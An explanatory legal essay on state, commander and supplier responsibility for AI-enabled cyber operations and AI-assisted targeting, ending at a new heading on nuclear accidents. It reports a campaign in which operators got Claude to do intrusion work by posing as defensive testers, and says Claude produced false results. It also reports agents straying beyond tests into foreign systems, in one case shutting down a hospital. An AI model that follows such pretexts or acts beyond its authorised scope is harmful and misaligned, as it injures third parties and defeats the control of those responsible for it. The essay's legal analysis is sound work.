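A state is responsible for everything its organs do in an official capacity, from the army to a local police force. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that attribution does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the individual act.

A state also cannot avoid responsibility by proving that its officials disobeyed orders. In the *Caire* case (1929), two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was held responsible because the officers had used their official position to carry out the killing. Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility now contains this rule, which covers officials who exceed their authority or ignore instructions while acting in an official capacity. It does not cover an officer who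 hacks from home to enrich himself, because he is acting as a private person.

Article 7 does not strictly apply to an AI agent, because the agent is not an official, but the operation is still the state's own. The unit that launched the agent is an organ of the state, and the launch was an official act, just as firing a missile is even if the missile veers off course. The agent's failure to follow instructions may still help the state argue that it broke no obligation. Whether an individual commander is guilty of a crime is a separate matter.

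### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got Claude to help by claiming that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also produced false results, including login details that did not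 work, so the operators had to check its output.

Anthropic said with high confidence that a "Chinese state-sponsored group" was responsible (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026, *When AI Agents Attack*), but its published account contains no evidence of who the operators were or what tied them to the Chinese state. "State-sponsored" is also not a legal category. Chen and colleagues distinguish technical attribution, which traces an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure, from political attribution, which publicly assigns blame. Legal attribution requires one of the links to a state that the articles recognise, and neither forensic evidence nor an accusation establishes such a link by itself.

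If the operators worked for a Chinese ministry or the armed forces, China would be responsible for the campaign, however much of the work Claude did. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe another operation, in which the Russian group APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with a tool that queried an open-source language model. Western governments identify APT28 as part of Russian military intelligence. If they are right, its hacking is Russia's own conduct, regardless of how closely Moscow supervised it.

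Even if the attack is firmly attributed to China, China may not have broken international law. No general rule forbids peacetime espionage, and copying data without damaging anything is a weak basis for a sovereignty claim. The intrusions into government agencies could be an exception if they interfered with the agencies' work.

The accusing state also normally has to prove its claim, and international law has no comprehensive rules on how. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect AI agents to make attribution harder, because one person can run thousands of them and machines can generate false clues. But hackers who rent a commercial model leave the developer a record of their instructions. That record can show who approved each step, though not who employed the hackers.

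### Control over private hackers

If the operators were private, attribution would depend mainly on Article 8, which covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

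In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organised armed groups. The state must support the group and help plan or coordinate its activities, but need not control each operation. The ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, and Chen and colleagues report that effective control remains the majority position in scholarship and case law. They think overall control could become a special rule for cyber operations but has not yet become one.

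If a Chinese ministry had paid the group that used Claude and helped it choose which industries to target, but had left the intrusions to the group, the ministry might have had overall control but not effective control. Even the overall control test might not be met, because a loose collection of hackers may not be organised enough. But if a ministry official had personally approved each break-in, each use of stolen passwords and each theft of data, China would probably have had effective control, even though the approvals would have taken only minutes. Automation could make effective control easier to exercise, because it leaves people fewer decisions to make.

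The form of the relationship matters most when an agent strays.

| Who runs the agent | When the state answers | If the agent strays |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces or another state organ | Whenever the organ acts officially | The state still answers |
| A company with public powers under domestic law | When it is using those powers | The state still answers |
| A company acting on the state's instructions | When it carries them out | The state usually does not answer |
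| A group under effective control | For the operation the state controls | The state answers if the act was part of that operation |
| Criminals whom the state funds or shelters | Only if it adopts their act as its own | The same |

In the hospital case, a security company's agent strayed from a client's network and shut down a foreign hospital. If a military unit had run the same test, its state would be responsible for the shutdown. If the armed forces had merely hired the company to test one network, the state would probably not be responsible, because the shutdown went beyond the company's instructions. If a statute had put the company in charge of national cyber defence and it was acting in that role, the state would be responsible. Governments can therefore reduce their legal exposure by giving risky work to ordinary contractors, which is a serious weakness in the rules when the contractors'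 tools choose their own actions.

### Harm from a state's territory

A victim that cannot prove control may still complain that the host state failed to stop the attack. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ did not find that Albania had laid them, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) it held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) traces the host state's duty back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States.

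The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps, but not to succeed. Okwori reports that Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom treat this duty as voluntary in cyberspace. Chatham House (2026) lists due diligence among the rules relevant to hackers who act for states, but warns that international law has important limits in constraining and punishing these hackers.

*Trail Smelter* suggests that a state's duty can cover attacks abroad by its companies' AI agents, since the smelter was also a private business. To hold the United States responsible for the OpenAI agents that entered Australian government systems in 2026, Australia would have to show that the United States knew about the intrusion, or perhaps should have known, and did not take reasonable steps. Australia would probably also have to show serious harm, and taking data from a website may not qualify. If OpenAI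 did not notice its agents leaving a test, American officials are unlikely to have known in time.

OpenAI has reported the earlier escapes to California's attorney general, whose office is an organ of the United States under Article 4. If there were later escapes, the United States would therefore find it harder to claim that it did not know of the danger. It could, however, cite California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a reasonable step.

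Okwori proposes that due diligence should include a duty to monitor networks. This would stop states from avoiding responsibility by not looking, but Okwori acknowledges that it would also reduce privacy.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states and permits self-defence against an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Most governments that have taken a position judge a cyber operation by comparing its consequences with those of conventional weapons. A cyber operation that opened a dam's gates and drowned a town would therefore be an armed attack. Most commentators regard Stuxnet, a program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a use of force, but they disagree about whether it was an armed attack. The Netherlands and France have left open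 the possibility that very severe economic damage could be enough.

The campaign that used Claude fell far short of both thresholds, because it stole information and caused no reported physical damage. If an agent deliberately disabled many hospitals and killed patients, there would be a strong case for calling it an armed attack. That case would be harder to make if the agent had unintentionally reached a hospital's systems, because in *Oil Platforms* (2003) the ICJ gave weight to the lack of proof that certain attacks had been aimed specifically at the United States.

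In that case, the court also considered whether the incidents together amounted to an armed attack, and found that they did not. *The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges* (Lubin and O. Y., 2026) argues for counting the cumulative injury of AI-enabled ransomware campaigns, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. The argument becomes more important as AI agents make small attacks easier to carry out, but adding up the injuries does not show that a state was behind them.

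### What a victim state may do

A state may always respond with lawful but unfriendly acts, such as expelling diplomats. If another state has broken international law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disrupting the servers behind an attack. Countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply, and they must be proportionate and involve no force. The victim must normally first demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the announcement and the offer when its rights need urgent protection.

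After an armed attack, the victim state may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defense and must report its response to the Security Council. The United States claims this right against any unlawful use of force, however small. If a state cannot identify its attacker, it can rely only on the plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and no other way to avert it.

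*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether a victim may use autonomous tools to respond. These tools are attractive because they are fast, but an agent that strikes back within seconds has little time to establish which state is responsible. If it targets the wrong state, the victim itself commits a wrongful act. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* finds that autonomy raises no new core legal issues in this field but increases the risk of violations.

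### A proposed score for human control

In October 2026 Nayak and colleagues proposed measuring how much control a state has over an autonomous cyber weapon, which they define as a system that selects its own targets and actions without human approval of each engagement. They rate five things from 0 to 1 and weight them by percentage: whether the state understands the system (25), can predict its actions (25), can override it (30), has time to intervene (10) and can audit it afterwards (10). Stuxnet scores 0.44 overall, with ratings of 0.60 for understanding, 0.55 for prediction, 0.29 for override, 0.35 for time to intervene and 0.30 for audit.

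| Incident | Target or effect | State blamed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Hidden access to American infrastructure | China | 0.66 |
| Stuxnet (2010) | Iranian centrifuges | United States and Israel | 0.44 |
| Industroyer (2016) | Blackout in Kyiv | Russia | 0.28 |
| Olympic Destroyer (2018) | Winter Olympics | Russia | 0.27 |
| AcidRain (2022) | Satellite modems | Russia | 0.24 |
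| WhisperGate (2022) | Ukrainian computers | Russia | 0.23 |
| NotPetya (2017) | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Russia | 0.23 |
| Shamoon (2012) | Saudi Aramco | Iran | 0.22 |
| Triton (2017) | Safety systems at a Saudi plant | Russia | 0.21 |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 systems, including British hospitals | North Korea | 0.20 |
| Industroyer2 (2022) | Ukrainian power grid, thwarted | Russia | 0.19 |

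The pass mark is 0.28 + 0.7π, where π is the probability that the target most likely to be civilian is civilian. It is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target (π = 1). All eleven incidents fail at both pass marks.

Nayak and colleagues concede that the weights are illustrative and that they have not convened an expert panel to set them. The 0.28 also assumes that military advantage must outweigh harm by fifteen to one, a ratio no court has adopted. When they had three instances of a language model repeat the scoring, the incidents scored even lower, but the one system that had passed, an imaginary defensive AI, fell from 0.91 to between 0.80 and 0.82 and failed. They also give the lowest rating wherever public information is missing, which favors their conclusion that the scores are low, although they say it works against it.

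The choice of incidents is a bigger problem. Nayak and colleagues leave out the SolarWinds espionage campaign and a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid because humans directed them, and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack because criminals carried it out. Yet they include Volt Typhoon, whose activity Microsoft described in 2023 as "hands-on-keyboard". Most of the other incidents they include involved conventional programs that spread or destroyed data by following fixed rules. The campaign that used Claude would probably fall outside the definition, because humans chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

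The framework also assumes that an attack can be attributed to a state, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Its proposed treaty text would make a state responsible for what its weapon does within the limits of its authorisation, unless the weapon had passed the test and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. Under the existing articles, a military unit's operation is attributed to the state even when the unit exceeds its authority. The proposal could therefore excuse a state when its weapon goes out of control, which is when victims would most need the existing rule.

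## Responsibility for AI-assisted killing in war

A soldier who kills an enemy fighter in battle usually commits no crime. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, permits such killing and regulates how armed forces carry it out. If an AI system helps to pick a target and the wrong people die, the state is responsible for what its armed forces did under the rules on attribution. Individual guilt depends on what each person did and knew, and often nobody is guilty even when the attack was unlawful.

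### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the late 1980s, circles an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. A decision-support system only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Most AI targeting that journalists have documented uses such systems.

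The difference between software that recommends targets and an autonomous weapon can be smaller in practice than in law. An officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds has little more influence over who dies than someone who switches on an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon released over open sea, where the only vessels are warships, may pose less danger to civilians than a hurried officer relying on bad software.

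### One strike from purchase to attack

Suppose an army buys software that combines satellite images, phone records and old intelligence files to rank buildings for attack. The software recommends attacking a barracks. An analyst forwards the recommendation, a colonel approves it and a pilot bombs the building. The barracks closed years ago and the building is now a clinic, where the bombing kills twenty patients.

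| Stage | Who acts | Main duty | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon review | The state, usually through military lawyers | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Nobody tests how the software handles outdated files |
| Nomination | The analyst | Help to verify that the target is military | The analyst does not look for newer images |
| Approval | The colonel | Verify the target as far as feasible, and refuse if the expected civilian harm is excessive | He trusts the ranking and expects no civilian deaths |
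| Attack | The pilot | Call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian | From the air, nothing looks wrong |

Most of these duties come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on targeting still bind them as customary law.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". An army that treats it as ordinary office software may never review it. An update can also make a review out of date by changing how the software ranks targets.

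The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The law sets no threshold for how much doubt rules out an attack. If targeting software rates a building as 80 per cent likely to be a barracks, the commander still has to decide whether that is enough, and cannot do so sensibly without knowing how often such ratings are wrong.

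Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available, so the twenty deaths do not by themselves make the attack disproportionate. The duty most clearly at issue here is precaution. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and a recent photograph might have shown patients at the door. Faster nominations from the software leave people less time to look for such a photograph.

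With an autonomous weapon, the commander must do all this before launch, and the situation may change before the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore recommends restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Such objects are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

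### When a targeting error is a war crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute. The United States, Israel, Russia and Iran are not members, but the court can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. It treats Palestine, including Gaza, as a member. National courts can also try war crimes.

The two crimes in the statute most relevant to targeting are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The colonel is probably guilty of neither. He meant to hit a barracks, and under Article 32 of the statute a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the mental element, even when a more careful officer would have avoided the mistake. The army may have breached its duty of precaution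 without anybody committing a crime.

Unless a particular crime has its own rule, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Katanga* judgment of 2014, ICC judges took the quoted phrase to mean virtual certainty. If the colonel knows that one in ten of the software's nominations is wrong, a mistake in this strike is foreseeable but far from certain.

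At the same error rate, 1,000 strikes would almost inevitably produce about 100 mistakes. A general who accepts that rate as policy for a whole campaign is easier to accuse than an AI company that keeps running risky tests, because he has knowingly accepted about 100 wrongful strikes. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that civilians were the object of the attacks, or that the expected harm in a particular attack was clearly excessive.

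The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with attackers. In *Galić* (2003), about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the trial judges held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In *Martić* (2007), the tribunal convicted a Croatian Serb leader for firing Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The rockets scattered bomblets so widely at that range that they could not hit a specific target in a city, and the judges treated his choice of weapon as evidence that he meant to attack civilians. A commander who sends an erratic autonomous weapon into a crowded town could face the same reasoning, though it would be much weaker if the system were right nine times out of ten.

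Human error already leads to few prosecutions. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because its investigation found that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital.

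People other than the attacker can also be guilty. Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly or through another person. An analyst who deliberately labels a clinic as a barracks could be guilty of committing the attack through the colonel and the pilot, even though both are innocent. A person who assists is guilty only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who knows that the files are out of date but stays silent to protect a contract does not have that purpose. A separate rule covers people who knowingly contribute to a group's crime, but only if the group intends to commit it.

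### The commander's liability

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for investigation. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

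The article applies only if subordinates committed a crime, which limits its use against generals who never ask how their software performs, even though its "should have known" standard is close to negligence. In the clinic case, the analyst, the colonel and the pilot all made an honest mistake, so the general above them has no crime to answer for. Replacing them with an autonomous weapon makes the article even less useful, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

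The article would apply if human subordinates began to misuse the software. For example, analysts might knowingly forward the names of civilians to meet a daily quota, and complaints might reach the general's headquarters. If he does nothing, he may be guilty even if he never read the complaints. But the measures expected of him must be realistic. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops abroad.

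### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know enough about what is happening and can control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control what it does next. Blaming them would then be unjust, and the machine cannot be held responsible either.

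Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned that the aircraft could choose wrongly. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and blaming the officer seems less fair the more autonomous the aircraft is. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

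The most direct reply is that people are to blame for fielding the weapon. A commander may not know which mistake the weapon will make, but he knows that it is unpredictable. This reply is convincing when the army skipped its tests or used the weapon somewhere it had never been tested. If the army tested thoroughly and a rare failure still killed someone, nobody may be to blame, as with a shell that has a hidden defect. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue along these lines in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), comparing weapons to other engineered products for which society sets a tolerable failure rate. Their argument fits accidents better than it fits Sparrow's aircraft, which attacks because it decides to, not because it malfunctions.

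The reply also establishes only that the commander is to blame for taking a risk, which is less than a murder conviction would need. Some lawyers therefore want recklessness to be enough for the existing war crimes, as judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held, or want a new offence. It could cover anyone who uses a weapon or targeting system while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk that it will strike civilians. A colonel who knew about the outdated files and approved the strike anyway would be guilty, but one who did not know about them would not. Armies would object that every attack involves risk and that judges would assess it with hindsight. Limiting the offence to unjustified risks answers part of that objection. Some national laws already go further. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, so a court martial could convict a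 careless officer without a new treaty, although the military chose not to hold a court martial after Kunduz.

A third reply is that the state remains responsible even if no individual is. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misread the information. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. That would compensate families, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, because taxpayers would bear the cost and no wrongdoer would be condemned.

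Sparrow's responsibility gap hardly arises with decision-support software, because a person approves each target. The legal requirement of intent prevents a conviction in the clinic case, and it also protected the crew at Kunduz. AI could greatly increase the number of such cases, because it lets an army attack far more targets without adding people to check them.

### What is known about Gaza

The most detailed account of AI targeting in Gaza comes from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people. A check of several hundred cases reportedly found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he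 spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A 20-second check would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, unless other people had already verified the target.

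The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The six officers' accounts support one another in important respects, but outsiders cannot check them against the system's records. The report also does not link a particular strike to an error by Lavender, as a prosecutor would need to.

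The most serious allegation for a criminal court concerns a human decision about how much civilian harm to accept. Two of the officers said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A fixed allowance could show what commanders expected, and the crime of disproportionate attack requires proof of that. The military denied this too, saying it assessed each strike individually.

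### What is known about the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In March the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the operation, that the US military had used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to suggest and prioritise targets. Maven incorporated Anthropic's Claude. The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they used AI to sift data but said humans always made the final decisions on what to strike.

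On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said that more than 160 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to the newspaper, the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and officers had used outdated intelligence to set the target's coordinates. The reports did not establish that AI contributed to the mistake, and outdated intelligence can mislead a human planner as easily as it can mislead a model.

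If the preliminary finding is right, the strike is legally similar to the clinic case. It may have breached the duty to verify the target, but a war crimes charge would fail unless someone knew the building was a school. Records from Maven might matter as much as testimony, since they could show whether the target came from the software, what evidence accompanied it and how long anyone spent reviewing it.

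The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armed forces have used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Sudan. It also quotes a campaigner who cited press reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### The companies that supply the software

Families of people killed by mistake may want to sue the software's maker, but American law strongly protects military suppliers. After the *Vincennes* disaster, relatives sued both the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that letting the families sue the manufacturers would defeat the purpose of the immunity Congress had kept for the government's combat activities in wartime.

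A separate defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A general-purpose AI model fits this test poorly because the Pentagon may specify how the model connects to its networks, but not how training shapes the model's answers. A model that invents coordinates might also fail to meet any specification that required accuracy.

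The combat defence also has limits. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued the contractor that had employed the bomber. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's alleged carelessness. A software company could still rely on the defence if the complaint was really about a military decision to attack. The defence would be harder to use if the company's own staff had ignored a known fault or disobeyed the military's instructions.

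Criminal liability for suppliers is rare. The ICC cannot try companies, and an executive who sells software for profit usually lacks the purpose of facilitating a crime, which the court's rule on assistance requires. Other courts have accepted knowledge of the crime as enough. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to the SS, knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. Selling an army a general targeting tool is very different from Tesch's case, because the tool has many lawful uses.

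### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can limit by contract how the military uses their products. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. It argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations, and said it did not intend to use the model for either of the prohibited purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons.

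Anthropic refused to drop the limits. On 27 February, the day before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

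Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different statute. Both rulings were interim and did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

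The dispute could affect liability in a way that neither side emphasised. A company that has warned the Pentagon that its model is unreliable in autonomous weapons has partly met the last condition in *Boyle*. If it later sells the model for that use, the warning also proves that it knew of the danger. Use limits alone do not protect the victims of targeting errors. Claude was reportedly used in Iran for decision support, which Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover.

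### What the Geneva experts agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a non-binding report containing a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to states the following week, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

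The elements begin by describing the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to In den Bosch in another United Nations transcript, capability is decisive, whatever purpose the designers had in mind. A drone with an optional autonomous mode would therefore count when someone uses it. A weapon counts if people name only a category of target, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects to attack, but not if people have already picked the specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. Software that recommends targets to a person falls outside this description, so the elements would hardly apply to the systems reported in Gaza and Iran.

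The July draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. In den Bosch explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he then replaced a requirement to ensure understanding with one to ensure that the weapon's operation "can be understood". This matters for responsibility because the earlier wording arguably required the commander to understand the weapon, while the later wording seems to require only that somebody could.

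The hardest bargaining was over the human role. The July draft required human judgement and control, with four practical measures to put this into effect. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, reports that the United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The United States said that existing law requires no fixed standard of control and that such a standard could restrict legitimate weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the transcripts, both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate refer to "control and human judgment", which applies "human" only to judgement. That word order apparently made agreement possible, because it leaves room to argue that the control can be technical.

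Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission limits that a human has approved. On that reading, an officer could satisfy the requirement by setting an area, a time limit and a type of target. One delegation argued during the debate that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, according to a United Nations transcript. Requiring a human decision does identify a person to investigate, but it does not show that this person had the intent that the crime requires.

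The accountability section has the same weakness. According to *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, the March draft stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines and referred to a chain of human command and control. Armenia said that the draft of 3 September kept human accountability and a responsible human chain of command, and in den Bosch lists responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes an earlier text that already held that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not machines. Such a principle stops an officer from blaming the software, but it leaves the Rome Statute unchanged, so the colonel in the clinic case would still not be guilty of a war crime.

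The draft omits several proposals, including the ICRC's call to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk striking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it warns that police forces and criminals might acquire them. By July the draft also no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. In September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed another paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing, because some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded like a treaty. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

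### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. The conference chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be binding.

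The agreement reached on 21 November was close to the European proposal. According to the legal news site Jurist, the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

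Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the conference. Jurist describes these states as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Stop Killer Robots also counts 130 supporting countries worldwide. That is more than the total membership of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so it must include countries outside the treaty. However, the CCW works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding mandate.

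The United States and Russia both object that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States prefers guidelines, and its military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026), a French news report, gives the further American argument that a treaty would favour adversaries who ignored it. The same argument could be made against any arms treaty, but it has more force here because an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely piloted one, and inspectors would struggle to tell them apart.

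Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting in mind. Austria warned that without common rules each state will develop its own interpretation. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Existing law arguably forbids the second group already, since it bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so the case for new law is strongest for the first group. A landmine-style ban would be much easier to apply than assessing case by case whether a weapon can recognise a person who is surrendering. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) argues for returning to that specific prohibition.

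Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW, so that no single government can block a text. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty has more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither.

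## Who pays for a nuclear accident

When a civil nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the people harmed usually don't have to prove that anybody was careless. In most countries with nuclear power, a special law makes the plant's operator pay. Governments passed the first of these laws in the late 1950s because American insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant and reactor makers feared claims that could ruin them. Under these laws, the operator pays whether the accident began with a cracked pipe or with bad advice from an AI system.

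### How the system works

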